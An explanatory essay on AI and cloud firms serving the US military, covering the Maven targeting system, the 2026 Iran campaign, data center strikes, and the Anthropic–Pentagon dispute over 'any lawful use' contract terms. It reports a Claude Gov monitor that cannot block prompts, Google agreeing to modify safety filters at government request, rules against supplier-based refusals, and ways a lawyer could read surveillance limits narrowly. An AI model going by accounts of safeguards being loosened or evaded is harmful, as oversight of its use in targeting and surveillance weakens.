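# AI and cloud companies in national defense: their exposure to attack and their obligations

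## How AI and cloud companies became part of national defense

Companies that build leading AI models now sell them to armed forces as well as to the public. Commercial cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over a network, also serve both. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, serves banks, news sites and streaming companies. It also hosts the Maven Smart System, software that helps the US military find and rank targets, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. One company can therefore serve civilian customers and military targeting teams from the same kind of data center.

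This raises three questions. Does the military work make the company's buildings and staff lawful targets in a war? What does the company owe civilian customers who depend on the same infrastructure? Can an AI developer keep its public promises about testing and limiting its systems once a military uses them in secret? The question about buildings became a practical one on March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

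### The layers of supply

A military that uses a commercial AI model usually depends on several suppliers. The model runs in a data center, a building full of servers with its own power, cooling and network lines. A cloud company runs many data centers and rents out their computing capacity. An AI developer trains a model and makes it available on one or more clouds. An integrator then connects the model to the customer's own data and builds the interface that people use. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, does this for Maven. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, runs data centers, sells cloud services and develops the Gemini models.

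Suppose an analyst at US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, wants to know what has changed at an air defense site over the past two days. (The request is invented, and its route is pieced together from published accounts of the system in early 2026.) The analyst types the question into Maven. Palantir's software gathers the relevant satellite images, surveillance feeds and intelligence reports, then passes material from them, with the question, to a language model. The model runs on remote servers rather than on the analyst's laptop, a ship or an aircraft. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, a service member's query to Claude, Anthropic's model, usually goes to a secure Amazon cloud that holds secret government data. Servers there compute an answer and send it back to Maven. The analyst checks it against the reports and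 decides whether to send it to the officers who choose targets.

The AI developer sees very little of this. The fullest public account of its position is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Commercial Claude has three protections: training meant to make it follow human intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that sets contractual limits on what customers may do with the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court found that the usage policy for military work is a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. The company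 also cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

### Where the machines stand

Cloud companies group their data centers into geographic regions. Each region contains several availability zones, and each zone consists of one or more data centers with separate power and network connections, so a fire or power failure in one zone should leave the others running. A bank that wants to stay online keeps copies of its data in more than one zone. If it fears losing the whole region, it also pays for a copy in another one. This design assumes that zones fail independently, which is reasonable for fires but less so for attacks, because an attacker can hit several zones at once.

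RUSI notes that cloud workloads can also move between regions more or less seamlessly, and that the large providers don't publish their client lists or where they run each client's work. An enemy looking at a data center from outside therefore has little chance of knowing whether it does any military work.

Cloud contractors must store American defense data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an authorized official approves another location, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. Its legal analysts, writing in March 2026, found no public information on whether any military had used the Gulf data centers that Iran struck. They noted, however, that AI works better on servers near the user when it must answer within seconds, and they thought that if any military did use the Gulf sites, it more likely ran AI there than stored files.

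James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that the department cannot train AI models on classified data in commercial data centers (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He wants Congress to fund a program called "AI Arsenal", in which contractors would operate government-owned data centers. So a bank and a military targeting cell may rely on the same company and the same type of data center without being in the same building. How often they share a building is not public.

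### From cloud contracts to operational systems

Governments drove the development of many earlier military technologies. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that AI came mostly from private companies with civilian customers in mind. A military that wants the best systems therefore has to buy them from those companies. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regarded the US Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracting.

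Cloud computing came first. On December 7, 2022, the Defense Department awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's notice *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) Contract Awarded*. A Pentagon spokesperson described it as four contracts sharing a $9 billion ceiling, according to AFP's *Pentagon awards $9 bn in cloud computing deals to four firms* (2022). The ceiling limits orders and does not show what any company earned. Lopez's *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (2022) reports that the purchase covered unclassified, secret and top secret work, from the continental United States to what the department's chief information officer called the "tactical edge", such as a ship or a small coral atoll.

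In September 2026 the department asked for bids on a successor contract worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. The competition is open to the large US commercial cloud providers, and bidders must show how they would separate and encrypt military data (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*).

Over the same years, Maven grew from an experiment into a system that commanders rely on. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to pick out objects in drone video, and in 2018 Google employees protested their company's part in it. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence feeds and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. A five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract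 to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling above $1 billion. Harper reports about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

The system now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These other uses complicate the legal question, because the same server may rank targets and later work on a budget.

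Defense agencies adopted language models later than cloud services, but more quickly. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic then received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department's chief digital and AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The office also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2025, each with the same ceiling.

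The widest rollout is GenAI.mil, a portal through which military staff use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a potential audience of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and much of the work is routine, such as planning documents, policy and travel forms. Daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly and daily totals are not directly comparable.

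Claude is not on the portal. The department wanted an any-lawful-use clause, which would let the military use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the dispute led to a supply chain risk designation and the lawsuit.

### AI in the Venezuela and Iran operations

Two operations in 2026 brought these systems to public attention, and the evidence about them is uneven. In January, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. On February 13 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters wrote in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The Business and Human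 Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* draws on a Guardian article, which noted that Claude's role was unclear even in the Journal's account.

In a statement carried by WRGA News, an Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on any specific operation and said that all use must comply with the company's usage policies. Anthropic's general terms forbid using Claude for violent ends, as The Guardian pointed out, but the policy for the department's platform partners was looser by January 2026. The court found that this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. If Claude only sorted intelligence before the raid, that would not necessarily have broken the terms.

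The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28. The American campaign is called Operation Epic Fury. In the opening days, Central Command spokesperson Captain Timothy Hawkins said that AI initially screened incoming data and people did the analysis and verification, according to a news story reposted by Jewish World Review. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools". American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, DefenseScoop reported. Cooper named no product and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

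Officials named Maven openly in September, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley runs the office that promotes such tools. His figure counts strikes and does not show how many targets the software proposed or how many of those analysts rejected.

The more detailed claims come from unnamed newspaper sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it was helping with real-time targeting and target prioritization, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*. According to the same reporting, Claude was part of Maven, and the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, during a campaign that struck about 1,000 in its first 24 hours. The Decoder, summarizing the Guardian, adds that Maven recommended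 weapons based on stockpiles and past performance and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. After an attack, it could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

These accounts differ from the official one in how close they place AI to the attack itself. Screening data is support work, but if the newspapers are right, the servers that proposed targets, weapons and legal justifications were contributing directly to the fighting. Some sources, including Georgia Tech, state Claude's role in both operations as fact. The reports are plausible because the department was already using Claude, but no official has confirmed them by name. When Chatham House wrote in March, no one had confirmed whether AI played any part in the bombing of an Iranian school that the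 Washington Post found on a US target list.

### The legal vocabulary

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whether any of this exposes a company to attack. It sets the rules on whom and what the parties to a war may attack, and it applies only during an armed conflict. Between states, an armed conflict begins when one engages in hostilities with another. Just Security argues that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain plainly met that test, so the law governed the strikes on the data centers regardless of which side was justified in fighting.

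Combatants are members of a state's armed forces. They may take part in the fighting, and the enemy may attack them. Everyone else is a civilian. The law protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, meaning acts that are part of the fighting itself. A cloud engineer or AI researcher is a civilian by default, regardless of what their employer has sold.

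The test for buildings is different. Attackers may target an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it effectively contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. This definition comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Iran has joined, but states accept it as customary law and the Pentagon's law of war manual uses it. Every other object is civilian. Because the law has no middle category, calling a data center "dual-use", meaning that it serves military and civilian users at the same time, does not settle its legal status. Even if a building is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

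### Four positions

People who accept these facts still disagree about what the companies should do. Some think a company should supply the military for every lawful use, because elected governments and the law, not a vendor, should decide how a military fights. Others would have companies supply the military but keep a few written prohibitions where the developer judges its system too unreliable or the use too dangerous. A third group would have companies refuse military work altogether, arguing that a supplier loses control of its technology at delivery but still shares responsibility for what follows. Still others would let companies sell to both military and civilian customers if they keep the two sets of systems separate, so that an attack on the army's servers does not also take down a hospital's.

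## The case for supplying every lawful military use

The Trump administration holds that a company that sells AI to the armed forces should let them use it for any lawful purpose. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, has argued for this position in court and in print.

### Who answers for a war

The argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress can cut off the money or call the responsible officials to testify, but nobody elects the head of a software company. A company that forbids some military uses of its product sets part of national defense policy while answering only to its owners. In an op-ed on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the America First Policy Institute called it obvious that in a democratic republic "only those accountable to the American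 people should wield this power".

The institute also filed a brief on the government's side in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a developer like Anthropic cannot sell into the defense system, market itself as indispensable, and then decide when the country may use its technology, because "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure".

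Thayer (2026) worries in *In Claude We Trust?*, also published by the institute, that vague terms, such as a ban on "mass surveillance," give whoever interprets them a say over the agency that has to obey them. He also asks what would stop Anthropic from making the same demands of other contractors, such as Palantir.

A supplier's veto matters most once a system has become part of operations. If a headquarters plans its strikes around a model that sorts incoming intelligence, and the model declines a request because a filter has misread it, the commander has to work around a rule that nobody in the chain of command wrote. The government raised this worry in court, arguing, according to Lawfare, that undisclosed guardrails built to carry out a company's private view of morality could endanger troops and civilians. A federal district judge has since ruled the government's measures against Anthropic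 unlawful. The monitor on that company's military model could not block anything, though other products may have filters that can.

This argument holds regardless of who is in office. A supplier that can veto military uses could withhold its technology from a war that Congress had authorized, or from the defense of an ally.

But even if officials should decide how the military uses AI, they can decide to accept limits. A defense secretary who signs a contract with a few prohibitions is exercising public authority too, and the Pentagon used Claude on such terms before it tried to remove them. Supporters can reply that these prohibitions restrict commanders in situations nobody foresaw. How much that matters depends on how fast the military can change suppliers. Thayer himself expects the government simply to use another system, just as Palantir took Google's place on Project Maven. If he is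 right, a company that refuses a use withholds its own product but does not block that use.

So far, replacing an AI supplier looks possible but slow. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, but was still using the company's models in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A seven-month transition is tolerable for office work but much less so during a military campaign.

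### The January 2026 memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this position an order in a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

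Hegseth's reasons concern speed and have little to do with democratic accountability. He describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what people intend.) He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. Bargaining with each developer over each prohibited use would presumably delay that.

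Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He told the chief digital and AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum. Both provisions are relevant to how much protection the word "lawful" offers.

An ordinary commercial license lists things the customer may not do, and the supplier can object when the customer does them. An any-lawful-use clause replaces that list with one test, which is whether the law permits the use. For example, a company's usual policy might forbid tracking people without their consent, and an intelligence unit might want to run the company's model over phone location records bought from a data broker. Under the usual policy, the company could call that a breach. Under the clause, the unit can go ahead if its own lawyers find no statute, regulation or order that prohibits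 it. An unlawful use would still fall outside the license, but the company would have to find out about it, probably without being able to see into the classified network where it happened, and then persuade a court.

The clause changes only the contract. A model may still refuse a request because of its training, and a filter may still block one. Whether the military can have those restrictions loosened depends on the rest of each agreement.

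### Which companies agreed, and to what

Until February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's most sensitive classified systems. That month Elon Musk's xAI signed an agreement to supply its model, Grok, a defense official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, reportedly without reservation (Abdullahi, *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, 2026). On February 28, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which included written conditions.

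Google followed in late April, and more of its deal's wording is public. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report, and Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. A Pentagon official did confirm the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

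eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a side condition from the reported text of the agreement. The parties agree that the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. These terms leave Google little to enforce, because "should not" is weaker than "may not", the restriction no longer applies once there is appropriate oversight, and Google has no stated power to decide what counts as appropriate. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

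Google also agreed to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reports. This goes further than the basic clause because it covers technical barriers as well as contractual ones. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract after more than 600 employees had urged the company to reject it. A company spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that offering the military access to commercial models, on industry-standard terms, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and that Google remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's defense is more modest than the America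 First Policy Institute's, since it claims only that these terms are responsible, not that a supplier has no business setting limits.

Google also kept some choice over what it builds. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a Pentagon prize competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. A company can therefore license a general-purpose model for every lawful use and still decline to design a particular weapon, though it gives up its say over what the military does with the model.

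On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted scope as "lawful operational use" and lists avoiding dependence on a single vendor as one aim. The release contains no contract text. For Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle, that phrase is nearly all the public knows about the terms. It doesn't show whether a cloud company that hosts other developers' models accepted the same duties as a company that trains its own.

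Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed Hegseth on this in July. Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and whether the department had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had refused to Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

Through a freedom of information lawsuit, The Intercept has since obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the prototype contracts that the department signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The pages include one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment. In September 2026 the outlet was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other three companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). All four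 prototype contracts provide for information to flow both ways between company and military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department. That complicates the accountability argument, which works best for a vendor that hands over a finished product and steps back. A company that helps adapt its models for military work knows more about their uses, and it is harder to say that the customer alone is responsible.

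### A narrower clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, tried a similar idea for AI purchases and then retreated. In March 2026 it circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which suppliers would grant an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would bar their systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not require the supplier to retrain the model. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, interprets this as aimed at filters that run while the model is answering, and warns that the distinction between filters and training might be thin in practice. A refusal that comes from training can look the same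 to the user as one that comes from a filter.

Industry objected, and a June revision dropped the any-lawful-purpose license. Under the revision, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version took effect on October 19. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes, but the license's return is not among them. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, and contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails.

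The same administration that demanded unlimited lawful use for the military accepted a narrower license elsewhere when suppliers pushed back. This suggests that the government can keep its authority over a purchase without an unlimited license. A defender of the military clause could fairly answer that a benefits office rarely has an urgent need to use a tool for something its contract did not foresee.

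### Where the law has gaps

A contract that allows every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does. Warren objects that the law leaves room for abuse in both the handling of Americans' data and the use of weapons.

The department regularly buys vast commercial datasets that include personal data on Americans, she writes. Such purchases are not new, but no team of analysts could follow the movements of millions of phones, so the size of the datasets gave people some privacy without any statute. An AI system can analyze all of the data, connect a phone to a home address and a political meeting, and write a profile of the phone's owner. A rule about how the government may collect information does not necessarily cover how it uses software to analyze that information. If no rule covers the analysis, the any-lawful-use clause allows it.

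Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous systems in war. The department's own Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite that policy. The Astral Codex Ten essay *All Lawful Use* makes the broader point that the department can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. It adds that contracts do not usually fix the meaning of "lawful" at the date of signing, so a company that accepts "lawful use" may later find that the term covers more than it did.

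Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board adds to the concern because Directive 3000.09 is not a statutory requirement. It is unclear whether the board could waive the directive, because the memorandum does not mention it and lists barriers that include testing, certification, contracting and data sharing. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive.

The gap is narrower in war than at home. An autonomous weapon must still comply with the law of armed conflict, including proportionality and the ban on attacking civilians, whatever the directive requires. No comparably detailed rules govern bulk analysis of purchased data about citizens.

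### Who checks the customer

Even where the law is clear, the department decides for itself whether it has complied. A supplier with a usage policy also has its own lawyers review that question, and the any-lawful-use clause ends this second review. Defenders of the clause reply that Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers already check the department's compliance.

Thayer wants Congress to settle the surveillance question, and in principle he has a good case. A statute binds the government whichever supplier it uses, while a company's usage policy covers only that company's product. But Congress has moved slowly. In April Axios reported that it was far from passing limits on military AI, although committees in both chambers planned to work on the annual defense policy bill over the summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to adopt a "five-second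 rule" to keep human approval of an AI weapon's actions from becoming a rubber stamp. Lawmakers also lacked information about the contracts, which made it harder to legislate. According to Warren, the department had ignored earlier congressional requests for details and disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

Courts can stop an unlawful program only if someone sues. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires showing a personal injury, and Astral Codex Ten points out that courts have often denied standing in surveillance cases. If a model analyzes someone's location history on a secret network, that person will almost certainly never know. Anthropic could sue because the government had acted against it openly. Judges are also cautious in wartime. When the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the government's measures against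 Anthropic, it cited "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

Military legal review is strongest on the battlefield, where lawyers advise commanders on targets, have detailed law to apply, and can see classified facts that no supplier sees. But they work inside the organization whose plans they review, and the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, leaves little time to review each one. If newspaper accounts of Maven are right, software had also begun to assess the legal grounds for strikes, so the lawyers may be relying on the product they are supposed to check. Warren asked how the department validates AI-generated targeting information. Legal review also cannot supply a missing rule. If no statute prohibits analyzing purchased location data, a military lawyer who does the job correctly will let the analysis go ahead.

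## The case for limits set by the company

A developer can use its contracts to prohibit uses of AI that the law doesn't address. People who favor this want AI companies to work for the military, and they accept that officials choose the wars and commanders choose the targets. But they think a developer should rule out a few uses in advance because, like a truck maker setting a maximum load, it knows better than its buyers how its product fails.

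Anthropic is the best-documented case, because its lawsuit put its emails with the Pentagon into a court record. On January 15, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits he proposed came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

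### What Anthropic allowed and what it barred

The limits allowed a great deal of military work. By January 2026, Anthropic's defense terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, also lists operational planning and simulation among the department's uses of Claude.

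Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter. Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, became responsible for its AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. Fortune (2026) also reported a ban on "lethal" and "kinetic" uses. The court found that Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions, but it kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

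Anthropic bases its limit on weapons on reliability. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and Anthropic told the courts that an error could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. He presented the limit as provisional, writing that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense and that he had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

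The weapons limit is also narrow. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. If Claude ranked targets in Iran, as newspapers reported, and an officer approved each one, that use would comply with the limit however little time the officer had to decide.

The main argument for the surveillance limit is that the law is out of date. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he, like Senator Warren, objects to using it to analyze the records about Americans that the government can buy without a warrant. He argued that any such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic also gave the department a technical reason for the limit, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

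The comparison with a truck's load limit fits the weapons restriction fairly well, although the department has its own knowledge of how Claude fails. The department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before the department approves it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The surveillance restriction is harder to defend as engineering advice. Anthropic's staff can explain what a model could do with the location records of a million phones, but whether the government should be free to use a model that way is a political question.

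### From the December meeting to the refusal

The department had accepted both restrictions before it objected to them. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), officials raised no objection when they began using Claude Gov. Senator Warren wrote in a letter published by her office that the department had also agreed to the restrictions in its July 2025 contract. Michael blames Biden administration officials, saying they were "asleep at the wheel" when they signed the first Anthropic deals. That may be a fair criticism of the 2024 arrangements, but Hegseth was already running the department in July 2025.

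In September 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, and the department asked for permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Michael recalled three months of "knockdown, drag-out negotiations", much of them spent on hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while people sleep, and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. Michael said Anthropic granted an exception for that case. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no human can react in time. Michael said Anthropic answered that he should call each time he needed an exception.

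Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer to the missile question outraged Michael. Anthropic has called Michael's account of the exchange "patently false". Michael gave substantially the same account in a court declaration, but dated the exchange to a meeting on December 4. The district judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and read Michael's account of the phone call as describing an offer to make exceptions to that policy.

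Hegseth's January 9 memorandum, with its any-lawful-use clause, left Michael less room to bargain. Michael and Amodei kept writing to each other, and Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that might have covered both the drones and the missiles.

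The raid that captured Maduro worsened the dispute. Michael says that a senior Anthropic executive afterwards asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude, and that Palantir took the question as a hint that Anthropic might cut off a future operation. Anthropic denies this and says it had only routine technical discussions with its partners. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or something else. Both sides agree that Amodei told the department he had no objection to this use of Claude.

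Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

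The remaining disagreement may have been small. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic and the department had settled most of the language. The department wanted to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers feared that this phrase would let the department decide that no override was appropriate. By this account, the department was eventually willing to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans.

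Michael called the surveillance issue a "red herring". He said the department is not the FBI and has no interest in invading people's privacy. He also asked why Anthropic, which gathers data from across the internet to train its models, should stop the government from buying databases. But Anthropic has much less power over the people in its data than the government does, because the government can investigate and arrest them.

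On February 26 Amodei published his refusal, writing that the company could not "in good conscience accede". He acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, as it had threatened to do. The courts have split over whether this was legal. The district judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

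### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, after about two days of talks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines, which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Yet the published contract language begins by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", a clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI relies on existing law, control of the deployment and its own staff to protect the red lines.

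The written limits rely mainly on existing law. Under the contract, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since no statute bans such weapons and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, the contract restricts the department about as much as its own policy does. The original surveillance language also relied on existing law. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other authorities, and it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

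OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen it. According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions on this point disagree. OpenAI's reading has some support in the weapons clause, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. The surveillance clause names statutes but does not exclude later amendments.

Control of the deployment is a separate protection. The model runs only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI also operates the filters and monitors around the model, which it calls a safety stack, and can update the classifiers, the programs that flag or block some requests. The company argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. That is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker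 one for a drone that stays connected, because a model in a distant data center could pick its targets and send it orders. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the condition made no difference because any such use would run in the cloud anyway.

OpenAI also promises oversight by its staff. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". The company does not say whether these employees will review individual uses or be able to stop them.

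On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal. The new text forbids the department from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

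The contract's restriction on commercial data may go further than the law, which otherwise lets intelligence agencies analyze that data freely. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, welcomed the restriction but described how an unscrupulous government lawyer would get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduces. FISA gives "surveillance" a technical meaning tied to intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who carried a certain phone near a certain street on a certain day might be neither. Carson was unsure whether the department would read the contract this way.

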